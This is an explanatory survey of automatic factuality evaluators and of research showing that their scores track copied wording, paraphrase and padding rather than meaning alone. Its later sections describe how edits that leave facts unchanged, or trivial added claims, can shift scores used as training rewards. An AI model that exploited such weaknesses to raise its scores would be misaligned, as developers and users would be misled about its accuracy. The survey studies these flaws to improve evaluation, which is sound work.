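# Gaming factuality metrics with edits that leave the facts unchanged

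## How automatic evaluators decide whether a source supports a claim

Automatic factuality evaluation uses software to check text, usually written by a language model, against a source document. Models have improved but still need checking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites Vectara's summarisation leaderboard, where the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent in October 2026. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to compare short model-written biographies with Wikipedia, at a cost of about four dollars per biography.

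Automatic evaluators do most of the checking of claims against sources. An evaluator, or factuality metric, takes a source document and a claim and returns a score for how well the document supports the claim. Researchers rank language models by these scores, and developers use them as rewards in training. Both uses assume that the score depends on the facts in the claim, but there is evidence that evaluators rely partly on whether the claim copies the source's wording.

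Suppose a source reads, "The company sold its last remaining ferry in 2019. It had run the island route since 1962." One claim copies the first sentence word for word, and another rewords it as, "In 2019 the firm sold the only ferry it still owned." A good evaluator should accept both and give them about the same score, because they mean the same thing. If the year in the copied claim is changed to 1962, a good evaluator should reject it, even though every word still occurs in the source.

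### What it means for a source to support a claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides the definition that underlies much of this work. A claim *s* is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree, at whatever level of confidence the tester sets, to the sentence "According to P, s". The claim can be worded differently from the passages and can be inferred from them. In the paper's running example, a passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to that passage, although the passage doesn't state his age.

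Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to accept a text only if the source supported all of it. A single wrong detail or misleading wording was enough to fail the whole text.

Many sentences cannot go through the test as they stand. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked against a source until the conversation around it supplies the person and the date. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to what linguists call an explicature, a sentence that stands on its own and has the same truth conditions as the original had in its context. There are usually several such sentences, and the definition lets any one of them represent the whole set. Attribution then depends on what a claim means, so two wordings with the same meaning cannot differ in whether a source supports them. By definition, a source that supports one of the two true ferry claims also supports the other.

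Support is also separate from truth. If the newspaper misprinted the year and the company sold its ferry in 2018, the newspaper still supports the claim that the sale was in 2019. The reverse is common in summarisation. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SummaC* that a summary can be accurate but inconsistent with its source if it adds correct background missing from the article. Min and colleagues, who use Wikipedia as their source, likewise ask whether it supports a fact, leaving aside whether the fact is true everywhere. "Factuality metric" is therefore a slightly misleading name for a tool that mostly measures support.

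### From a score to a verdict

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) define an evaluator as a function A(d, c) → {0, 1}, which returns 1 if the claim *c* is attributable to the document *d* and 0 if it is not. The evaluator normally computes a score between 0 and 1, then applies a threshold of 0.5 to reach a verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced both an evaluator and a widely used benchmark, sets the threshold at the midpoint of each evaluator's range. A rewording can therefore lower a score from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the verdict, while a smaller drop from 0.55 to 0.45 flips it.

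A verdict of 0 means that the source either contradicts the claim or does not address it. Merging these two cases loses little in practice. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had annotators compare 320 claims from model responses with web search results. The annotators found that the results contradicted only 9 of the claims and were inconclusive for 135.

### Entailment and question answering

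An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data consist mostly of single sentences. Laban and colleagues found that it does badly when the premise is a whole document. In their example, a model gave a three-sentence summary an entailment probability of 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

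Their remedy, SummaC, runs the model on every pair of one document sentence and one summary sentence, and keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence. In the same example, the three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the bad third sentence now stands out. The summary's score is the mean, 0.67, which would be 0.985 without the third sentence. A score of 0.67 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, although the summary would fail under Rashkin's definition. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores, because a single maximum can easily be an error of the entailment model.

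QuestEval (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) picks out the nouns and names in a summary, and one model writes a question for each, with that noun or name as the answer. Another model answers the same questions from the source document. QuestEval then scores the word overlap between each pair of answers, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for an exact match, and averages the scores.

For the reworded ferry claim, QuestEval might ask "Who sold a ferry in 2019?", with the expected answer "firm". The answering model would return "company" from the source, and the word overlap would be zero. Scialom and colleagues knew about this problem and give the example of "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics". They kept word overlap because the alternative, checking only that the source contains some answer, would accept wrong answers. QuestEval's dependence on wording is therefore clear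 from its formula, without a study of its behaviour.

QuestEval also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary can answer them. The final score combines both directions, so a fully supported summary loses points for leaving out important material. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the support score alone correlated better with the consistency ratings (0.465) than the full score did (0.420).

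### Trained evaluators and prompted models

Specialised evaluators are smaller language models with extra training for this one job. UniEval, described by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, puts a yes-or-no question about the summary to a model called T5 and computes

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

UniEval's score is the model's probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. For consistency with the source, UniEval scores each sentence and averages the results. Its positive training examples are reference summaries. The negative examples are the same summaries after a program has swapped in antonyms, changed numbers, replaced names or cut grammatical units from sentences.

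*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) describes AlignScore as a RoBERTa model trained on a range of tasks, plus a procedure that splits the texts and combines the partial scores.

MiniCheck owes most of its performance to its training data. Its makers split a human-written claim into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined, then paraphrases all the sentences in one document. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gives a second document that no longer supports the claim. The same claim therefore appears in training as both supported and unsupported, and the model has to check every fact to get the label right. About 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset were enough, whereas AlignScore used 4.7 million.

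An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a score or a label, and it needs no special training. Ramprasad and Wallace, for instance, use GPT-4o-mini this way. The prompt defines support, and definitions differ. *InsightRAG* (2026) includes a citation-checking prompt that tells the model to consider only whether the cited paper supports the claim and to use no outside knowledge. These instructions agree with Rashkin's test. But the model chooses among full, partial and no support, and the reported rate counts partial support as support, which Rashkin's test does not allow.

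Prompts also have to separate whether a source is on topic from whether it supports the claim. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, ask their judges about each separately. One of their test claims describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook page is relevant but does not support the claim, because it defines Taylor series as infinite sums.

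Some judges split the text into claims within a single call, rule on each and combine the rulings, as in *VERDI* (2026). Whether this helps depends on what the label is meant to measure. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared several designs on questions from the ASQA dataset, where half of the test answers left out part of the reference. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, accuracy was 78 per cent when it split the answer, 85 per cent when it made one overall judgement, and 97.5 per cent when it split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part. This is weak evidence against splitting answers, because Zhang's ASQA labels depend on completeness, and a source can support every claim in an incomplete answer. On a different dataset, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, splitting the answer did at least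 as well as the overall judgement for every judge.

The newest type of evaluator, the decision model, dates from 2026. It answers closed questions with a probability and generates no text. Hobbs and Hinson combine two decision models with a general language model, and their system counts evidence against a claim only when two of the three agree.

### Long responses and long documents

Unlike the methods described so far, FActScore, developed by Min and colleagues, handles long responses and does not need a supplied document. A language model breaks the response into atomic facts, the system retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a model decides whether the passages support it. The response's score is its factual precision, the fraction of its facts that are supported. The evaluated model's final score is its average over the prompts it responded to. FActScore weights every fact equally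 and does not penalize a response for containing few facts.

SAFE replaced Wikipedia with web search. As Song and colleagues describe it, SAFE extracts claims, rewrites them to resolve vague references, removes those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest against search results. They object that it extracts far too much, including items like "3.2 is a number", and that it can split one sentence into several overlapping claims, each counted in the score. Their own pipeline, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and checks each against up to ten Google results.

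SAFE and VeriScore both account for the number of supported claims with a score called F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a response makes 10 claims and 8 have support, precision is 0.8. With K set at 20 supported claims, recall is 8/20 = 0.4, and F1@K is 0.53. *HalluLens* (2025) reports SAFE results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8 per cent, but reached only 73.5 on F1@64, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

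Splitting claims is necessary for searching, since a search engine needs a specific query, but it may not be necessary for the verdict. *MiniCheck* tested this on claims of about one sentence. Splitting them first raised GPT-4's average accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4 points.

Long documents cause a different difficulty, because many evaluators accept only a few hundred words at a time. The standard solution is to cut the document into chunks of whole sentences, score the claim against each chunk and keep the maximum:

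A(d, c) = max over k of A(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c).

An evaluator that splits a document into chunks accepts a claim if any one chunk supports it. It can therefore miss support for claims that combine facts from distant parts of the document, since no single chunk may contain all the evidence. Godbole and Jia measured the effect of chunking by making Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, an evaluator with a long input window, work in chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). On documents long enough for chunking to matter, it accepted claims about 6 per cent less often on average.

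*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses a related method that retrieves evidence before scoring. For each summary sentence, it finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds their neighbours on both sides. It keeps the sentence's best score among these snippets, then averages the best scores over the summary. For the same summaries and the same European human rights judgments, AlignScore's average was 0.36 with no neighbours and 0.64 with two on each side.

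### Measuring copied wording and counting errors

To test whether evaluators are influenced by a claim's wording, researchers need to measure how much of it is copied from the source. One measure is ROUGE-2 precision, the share of the claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the source. The copied ferry claim has nine words and therefore eight such sequences, from "the company" to "in 2019".

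| Claim | Does the source support it? | Sequences found in the source | ROUGE-2 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sold its last remaining ferry in 2019. | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| In 2019 the firm sold the only ferry it still owned. | Yes | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| The company sold its last remaining ferry in 1962. | No | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |

An evaluator that used only ROUGE-2 precision would reverse the correct judgments on the last two claims. No evaluator described above is that crude, but copied claims are often correct, so an evaluator can come to rely on word overlap and still score well on a benchmark.

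Benchmarks compare an evaluator's verdicts with human labels. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attributable claims that the evaluator accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unattributable claims that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Suppose that a test set has 80 attributable and 20 unattributable claims:

| Evaluator | Attributable claims accepted | Unattributable claims rejected | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
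|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Strict | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Plain accuracy would be 82 per cent for the lenient evaluator and 58 per cent for the strict one, mainly because most claims are attributable. Balanced accuracy removes that effect, but it makes two very different evaluators look the same. Leung and colleagues instead report the false positive rate (1 − TNR) and the false negative rate (1 − TPR).

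The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark from *MiniCheck* that pools human-labelled pairs of documents and claims. In 2024 AlignScore averaged 70.4 per cent balanced accuracy on it, the best MiniCheck model 74.7 and GPT-4 75.3. By November 2026 the best averages were about 79.5, from the decision model nimble-v4-max and from the system of Hobbs and Hinson. The comparison is rough because the benchmark has grown from ten datasets to eleven, but the progress is modest given how greatly language models changed in those two and a half years. Scores also vary widely by dataset, with Hobbs and Hinson's system scoring 91 on one and 60 on another. Two of the three models inside that system are lenient when used alone, each accepting about 89 per cent of supported claims and about 33 per cent of unsupported ones.

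### Equal meaning, equal score

If two claims *c* and *c′* mean the same, then A(d, c) should equal A(d, c′) for every document *d*, and the scores behind the verdicts should be close. This follows from Rashkin's definition, and Mujahid and colleagues state the same requirement for whole summaries. An evaluator that accepts everything is perfectly consistent across rewordings, but its TNR is zero. Consistency is therefore useful only in an evaluator that can also tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

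An evaluator that depends on wording can make at least two kinds of error, even when nobody is trying to cheat. It may reject the reworded ferry claim because so little of it matches the source. Errors of this kind lower the TPR and penalise systems that paraphrase. It may also accept the 1962 claim because nearly all of it matches, which lowers the TNR and favours systems that copy with small mistakes.

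Gaming a metric requires a person or training process to select changes to a text because they raise its score. Ramprasad and Wallace measure how scores respond to harmless edits, and separately try to raise scores by adding sentences without content. An evaluator can be unstable and still hard to exploit. For example, if every rewording of a copied sentence lowers the score, the evaluator penalizes honest paraphrasers but gives nobody a way to raise a score by rewording.

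Padding, meaning added text that corrects nothing, changes a summary's content, so it needs a separate requirement. Padding should not raise a flawed summary's score to that of a corrected one. Some scoring formulas conflict with this requirement. For example, a response with 6 supported claims out of 10 has a factual precision of 0.60. Adding one trivial supported claim raises this to 7 out of 11, or 0.64, even though the evaluator has judged every claim correctly and the four unsupported claims remain.

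## Do evaluator scores follow copied wording?

The earliest evidence is correlational. Researchers take machine-written summaries and chatbot responses that people have already labelled, measure how much each one copies from its source, and compare that with the evaluator's scores.

Copying is itself a sign of accuracy, because a system that copies whole sentences has few chances to make a mistake. Suppose that sources support 80 out of 100 claims that overlap heavily with their wording and 40 out of 100 claims that overlap little. An evaluator that never errs accepts those 120 claims, and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.41 with overlap (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A correlation with copying therefore counts against an evaluator only if it is stronger than the correlation between copying and the human labels.

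### Density as a rival to trained evaluators

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, made this comparison for an older generation of evaluators. They begin with a definition. Let *H* be the human score of a text, *F* the evaluator's score and *S* some simple attribute, such as length. *S* is a spurious correlate if it correlates with *H* in the data that researchers normally use to test evaluators, but not in a carefully constructed test set. The evaluator is spuriously correlated with *S* if

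1. *F* and *H* correlate highly in the usual data but not in the constructed test set, and
2. *F* still correlates with *S* in the constructed test set.

Their example is a collection of chatbot replies, half professionally written and half ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would appear to measure reply quality very well on that collection, but it would be useless if every reply were grammatical.

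For summaries, they suspected density, which measures the length of the passages a summary copies from its source. They also measured coverage, the share of the summary's words that occur anywhere in the source. The two can differ a lot. For example, 7 of the 11 words in the reworded ferry claim occur in the source, but the claim copies no passage longer than "in 2019".

Durmus and colleagues ran two evaluators, FactCC and DAE, on summaries that 16 summarisers had produced from CNN and Daily Mail articles. People had rated these summaries for faithfulness to the articles. FactCC is a classifier trained on sentences from news articles that a program had altered. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary, and its training data include human annotations of individual words and links.

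| Evaluator | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density measures copied passages and ignores meaning. On its own, it matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC, though both of those models were trained to judge factuality.

The table also passes the test described above. Density's correlation with the human ratings was close to DAE's, so a perfect evaluator would have had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with density. DAE's correlation with density was 0.76. The raters' inconsistency may explain part of the gap, because it weakens every correlation with human ratings but not the one between DAE and density. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because roughly three quarters of the variation in the ratings would then have to be noise.

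Durmus and colleagues found the same thing in dialogue. They used chatbot replies based on Wikipedia passages, with human judgments of whether the passage entailed the reply. Scores from MNLI+Adv, an entailment evaluator, correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with the human judgments (0.37). Coverage and density both predicted the human judgments significantly better than MNLI+Adv did.

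### Ranking systems that rarely copy

People often use evaluators to decide which of two systems is better, so Durmus and colleagues also counted how often each evaluator ranked two summarisers in the same order as the human ratings, across the 120 possible pairs of 16 summarisers. They then repeated the count for only the summarisers that were both faithful (a human rating above 4.5 out of 5) and abstractive, meaning that they mostly reworded the article (a density below 30). This group included the best systems of the time.

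| Measure | Pairs ordered correctly, all systems (%) | Pairs ordered correctly, faithful abstractive systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |

Over all pairs, both evaluators look useful, although neither beats density. Within the faithful abstractive group they do worse than a coin toss.

Durmus and colleagues attribute the fall to the similar densities of the systems in the group, which mean that density barely distinguishes them. That would explain a fall to about 50 per cent, but a result below 50 means that the systems with higher scores tended to be the ones that people rated slightly lower. This reversal could easily be an accident, because there are so few systems and their ratings are all between 4.5 and 5. It is safer to conclude that FactCC and DAE gave no useful information about these systems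 than that they were reliably wrong.

The group serves as the definition's constructed test set because density no longer tracks the human ratings there. FactCC and DAE also lose their agreement with those ratings, as the definition requires. Their accuracy falls to nearly the same level as density's, which is indirect evidence that their scores still follow density within the group.

### Training the dependence away

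Durmus and colleagues then tried to build an evaluator that could not use density. Its encoder, a pretrained language model called Electra, turns an article and its summary into a list of numbers. One predictor uses these numbers to estimate whether the summary is faithful, and another uses them to estimate the summary's density.

In ordinary training, the errors of both predictors would push the encoder towards numbers that help with both tasks. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the push that comes from the density predictor. That predictor goes on learning to read density from the encoder's numbers, while the encoder shifts in whatever direction makes density harder to read. If θ stands for the encoder's parameters, η for the step size, and L_faith and L_dens for the errors of the two predictors, each training step is

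θ ← θ − η (∂L_faith/∂θ − λ · ∂L_dens/∂θ).

The minus sign before λ is the reversal. The weight λ rises gradually from 0 to 1, so early training concentrates on faithfulness and the pressure against density comes later.

At least on these systems, the method produced an evaluator whose scores followed copied wording less closely. Their correlation with density was 0.28, compared with 0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE. The new evaluator ordered 85.3 per cent of all pairs correctly, and 59.2 per cent of pairs in the faithful abstractive group.

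The fairest comparison is with a version of FactCC that Durmus and colleagues retrained on Electra. It had the same encoder and synthetic training data but no density predictor, and it ordered only 27.7 per cent of pairs in the group correctly. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it comes from changing the evaluator instead of observing it. If FactCC's link with density were a harmless by-product of judging faithfulness well, suppressing it should not have improved the rankings. Still, the 59.2 per cent achieved with the density predictor is not far above guessing, and the training targeted only density. An evaluator's scores can also depend on other surface features, such as length or shared names.

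### Error rates at each level of overlap

FactCC and DAE are now obsolete, and correlations over a whole dataset mix the evaluator's correct decisions with its mistakes. Holding the human label fixed separates the two. A perfect evaluator accepts every claim that annotators marked as attributable, however it is worded, so its TPR is 100 per cent at every level of overlap. If an evaluator's TPR changes with overlap, the change must come from its mistakes or the annotators'. The same reasoning applies to the TNR on unattributable claims.

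Godbole and Jia did this with five evaluators on the validation set of LLM-AggreFact. They prompted two general OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judges. The other three, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and two smaller models built on Flan-T5 and RoBERTa, belong to the MiniCheck family. All five date from 2024 or earlier. Averaged over datasets, their TPRs ranged from 71 to 88 per cent and their TNRs from 65 to 76 per cent.

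Typical overlap differs between tasks, so Godbole and Jia sorted the datasets into five groups: summarisation, checking chatbot responses, checking Wikipedia sentences, long-form question answering, and generating text from structured data. Within each group, they divided the claims into five bins by ROUGE-2 precision and computed the TPR and TNR for each bin.

All five evaluators had a low TPR on supported claims with little overlap, so they rejected many accurate paraphrases. They also had a low TNR on unsupported claims with high overlap, catching only about half of them in summarisation and long-form question answering. Both kinds of error are what one would expect from the ferry example.

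Two of the summarisation datasets, AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum, indicate the size of the effect. Both contain summaries by BART and Pegasus, two summarisers from before the era of chatbots. CNN summaries tend to copy long passages, whereas XSum summaries are single sentences that mostly reword the article. The percentages below are calculated from the error rates that Godbole and Jia report.

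| Evaluator | TPR, CNN | TPR, XSum | TNR, CNN | TNR, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.8 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 74.2 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 94.0 | 71.6 | 30.5 | 74.7 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 90.0 | 73.4 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 85.2 | 59.6 | 33.9 | 73.6 |

Every evaluator is lenient on the CNN summaries and much stricter on the XSum ones. GPT-4 Turbo accepts nearly all the supported CNN summaries but also 71 per cent of the unsupported ones. However, the datasets differ in claim length as well as in copying. A claim in the CNN set is a whole summary of about three sentences, so a single error has more correct text around it.

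### Two other explanations for the pattern

Do these evaluators actually rely on overlap? The error rates suggest it, but two other explanations predict the same slopes.

One possible explanation is that the claims differ in difficulty. Checking a supported claim with little overlap often requires recognizing a synonym, doing a calculation or combining facts, as with George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. An unsupported claim with high overlap often has one wrong detail in a copied sentence, and Godbole and Jia suggest that evaluators may struggle to spot such small inconsistencies. A careful person who ignored overlap might also make more mistakes on these two kinds of claim than on others.

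The other possible confounder is labelling error, which can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that the sources support 950 of 1,000 claims with high overlap, and that annotators mislabel 4 per cent at random. They mark 38 supported claims as unsupported and 2 unsupported claims as supported, so 86 claims end up with the label "unsupported". A perfect evaluator rejects only the 48 of these that really are unsupported, so its measured TNR is 56 per cent, close to the "half" that Godbole and Jia found. The assumptions aren't extreme for news summaries, since annotators marked between 4 and 18 per cent of each system's summaries in AggreFact-CNN as unsupported. By the same arithmetic, if most claims with little overlap are unsupported, a few labelling errors will lower the measured TPR for those claims. Godbole and Jia name label accuracy as a possible confounder and leave it to later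 work.

These evaluators measure more than overlap. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B have nearly the same balanced accuracy, so if both measured only overlap, they should reject largely the same claims. Godbole and Jia found that on 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one of the two were rejected by both.

The MiniCheck results are also hard to explain by overlap alone. MiniCheck's training data pairs near-identical documents, only one of which supports the claim, which should have made overlap a poor predictor of support. Yet the smaller MiniCheck models show the same slopes as the others. Either some dependence on overlap remained after this training, or part of the pattern comes from difficult claims and wrong labels.

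### Overlap spread across a long document

Godbole and Jia also used overlap to find out which claims Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejects when it reads documents in chunks instead of whole. For each claim, they computed

R2-diff = ROUGE-2(d, c) − max over k of ROUGE-2(d⁽ᵏ⁾, c),

where ROUGE-2 stands for ROUGE-2 precision and d⁽ᵏ⁾ for the *k*-th chunk of the document. R2-diff is zero if one chunk contains every matching word sequence, and positive if the matches are spread over several chunks.

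For example, the claim "The ferry the company sold in 2019 had run the island route since 1962" has 13 two-word sequences. Three occur in the source's sentence about the sale and six in its sentence about the route, so the full source gives a ROUGE-2 precision of 9/13. If a chunk boundary falls between the two sentences, the better chunk gives only 6/13, and R2-diff is 3/13, or 0.23.

When R2-diff was positive, chunking flipped more than 10 per cent of verdicts from "supported" to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets. Flips in the other direction stayed below 5 per cent. When R2-diff was zero, fewer than 10 per cent of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11 datasets. Godbole and Jia attribute these changes to noise in the evaluator.

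Chunking lowered the TPR far more on some datasets than on others. On long documents from WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite, the TPR fell from 84.4 to 63.3 per cent, while the TNR rose only from 86.5 to 90.6. On one set of long-form answers, the TPR fell only from 94.3 to 92.0.

The evaluator, claim and label are the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that chunking causes rejections, but not that the evaluator counts matching words. When no chunk contains all the facts, the evaluator is right to reject the claim on every chunk, and R2-diff only helps to locate such claims.

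Chunking may also explain some of the rejected paraphrases in the overlap test, since the MiniCheck model built on Flan-T5 processes long documents in pieces. But chunking cannot explain all of them, because Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B processed the documents whole in that test and still rejected paraphrases more often than copied claims.

### Summaries that surface features get wrong

ROUGE-2 precision is only one surface feature. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network on several to predict whether a human annotator marked a summary as factual. According to the 2024 first version of their paper, this classifier performed about as well as the leading evaluators. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, because it learned from human labels, while some of the evaluators learned mainly from synthetic examples.

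Ramprasad and Wallace examine features that include word overlap, the share of new words, shared names, conciseness and similarity of meaning as measured by another language model. Similarity of meaning is hardly a surface feature, and they concede that readers could dispute how shallow some of their predictors are. They argue that none of the features reliably measures factual consistency on its own.

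The version presented at NeurIPS 2025 uses the classifier to sort summaries by difficulty. The classifier gives each summary a probability of being factual, and its confidence is the distance of that probability from 0.5, so a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.4. The sorting depends on whether the prediction agrees with the human label and where its confidence ranks.

| Classifier's prediction | Confidence in the top 80 per cent | Confidence in the bottom 20 per cent |
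|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the human label | Easy | Medium |
| Disagrees with the human label | Hard | Medium |

A summary is thus hard when its surface features clearly suggest the wrong answer. The ferry claim with the wrong year would probably be hard, since its wording looks copied but the source does not support it. The reworded claim that the source supports would probably be hard too.

The summaries came from five datasets. AggreFact and FacEval contain news and dialogue summaries by older systems. LLM-AggreFact, LLM-Dialogue and GenAudit contain text by large language models. LLM-AggreFact covers many kinds of task, and GenAudit covers news, Reddit posts and clinical material. Ramprasad and Wallace trained and tested the classifier on different datasets, so it could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one dataset.

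They tested six evaluators: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini with a scoring prompt. For each level of difficulty, they computed the AUC, the probability that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen factual summary a higher score than a randomly chosen unfactual one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The classifier would have an AUC of 1 on the easy summaries and 0 on the hard ones, because it classifies every easy summary correctly and every hard one incorrectly. An evaluator that used only the same features in the same way would show the same drop. An evaluator whose mistakes were unrelated to these features would score about the same at every difficulty level.

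All six evaluators did best on the easy summaries and substantially worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, the two oldest, declined sharply. The other four did better than those two on the medium summaries, and on the hard ones UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini were more robust than AlignScore. Every evaluator therefore shares some mistakes with a classifier that checks no facts, but the newer evaluators also detect something the classifier misses.

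Training on good and bad examples that look almost alike may have helped UniEval and MiniCheck. This is a guess, since Ramprasad and Wallace did not vary the training data.

Labelling errors are an even greater problem here than in the overlap test, because the sorting rule puts most of them in the hard group. Suppose that the classifier is right about 800 of 1,000 summaries, always with high confidence, and that annotators mislabel 5 per cent of the summaries at random. Of the 800, 40 have the wrong label, so the classifier's correct predictions count as mistakes and these summaries go into the hard group. The group also contains the 190 correctly labelled summaries that the classifier got wrong, so 17 per cent of its labels are wrong, compared with about 1 per cent in the easy group. Even a perfect evaluator would appear to do worse on the hard summaries because of these labelling errors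 alone.

Difficulty is a problem for this test too. The classifier fails on heavily reworded accurate summaries and on copied ones with a small error, which may need the most careful reading. The differences between evaluators are more informative than their shared drop. All six were tested on the same summaries with the same labels, so neither explanation easily accounts for why AlignScore did worse than MiniCheck on the hard ones.

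Evaluators with similar correlations can behave very differently. When Ramprasad and Wallace compared scores with each surface feature separately, QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini were among the evaluators whose scores correlated most strongly with two-word overlap, at above 0.4. QuestEval's formula explains its correlation, but GPT-4o-mini has no such formula. GPT-4o-mini was also among the more robust evaluators on hard summaries, and its scores changed little when Ramprasad and Wallace had summaries reworded without changing their meaning. Distinguishing the two kinds of behaviour therefore requires an experiment that changes the wording itself.

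## What happens when only the wording changes

In a controlled rewriting experiment, researchers reword a claim without changing its meaning and score both versions against the same document. If the two verdicts differ, researchers know that one is wrong without needing a human label. Labelling errors, which weakened the studies of copied wording, therefore can't explain the difference. Difficulty still could explain it, because a rewrite may be harder to read than the original. Another weakness is that language models write most of the rewrites and may change the meaning, in which case the score should change too.

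### Early tests

In 2019, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues tested six systems that check short claims against Wikipedia (*Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*). They wrote 61 rules for rewriting claims that follow common patterns. Only 19 keep the meaning, such as one that turns "X was directed by Y" into "Y is the director of X". The other 42 negate the claim and reverse its label. They also had a program swap in synonyms, then translate each claim into another language and back.

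The six systems fell short of a perfect score by 66 points out of 100 on these automatic paraphrases, compared with 45 on unmodified claims. The 66-point shortfall overstates the systems' weakness, because many of the paraphrases were faulty. Thorne and colleagues inspected about 100 claims from each method and found that only 34 per cent of the automatic paraphrases were grammatical and still had the right label, compared with 89.5 per cent of the claims produced by hand-written rules. They therefore multiply the shortfall by the share of valid rewrites, which gives an adjusted shortfall of 22 for the automatic paraphrases, about half that of the unmodified claims.

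In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) set five conditions for a factuality metric. It should have sensible upper and lower bounds, give lower scores as errors accumulate, respond to every type of error, work in every domain and agree with human judgments. None of the five requires the score to stay the same when only the wording changes. To test metrics, they inserted one to three errors into human-written summaries and checked whether the scores fell. On one-sentence BBC summaries, ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, rose slightly as they added errors that did not involve names. This kind of test can expose a metric that misses errors, but it can't show whether a metric penalises paraphrase.

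Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, tested six evaluators on two kinds of supported claim. Some were sentences copied from the source, and others were sentences from human-written reference summaries, which reword it heavily. FactCC accepted 73 per cent of the copied sentences and 41 per cent of the reference sentences. FEQA, which generates and answers questions as QuestEval does, accepted 81 and 37 per cent. Among the entailment models, one built on BERT accepted about 77 per cent of both, while one built on RoBERTa accepted 93 and 52 per cent. But the copied and reference sentences state different facts, so these differences can't be attributed to wording alone.

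### A real correction against a harmless rewrite

For a matched comparison, Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries from GenAudit that annotators had marked as inconsistent with the source, each paired with a human correction that changes as few words as possible. They then prompted GPT-4 to reword the summaries without changing their meaning. They used separate prompts for paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening, reordering the sentences, replacing words with synonyms, using a narrower vocabulary and introducing an equivalent negation.

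A good evaluator should raise its score for the correction and leave it nearly unchanged for the rewrites, since rewording a flawed summary doesn't fix its errors. Only GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, came near this, consistently scoring the corrected summaries higher and changing its scores little for the rewrites. AlignScore and UniEval responded to corrections, but they were also overly sensitive to harmless edits, as was SummaC-Conv. For some evaluators, a harmless edit shifted the score more than a genuine correction did. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully when people fixed the errors, and in the 2024 version of the paper, neither did SummaC-Conv's.

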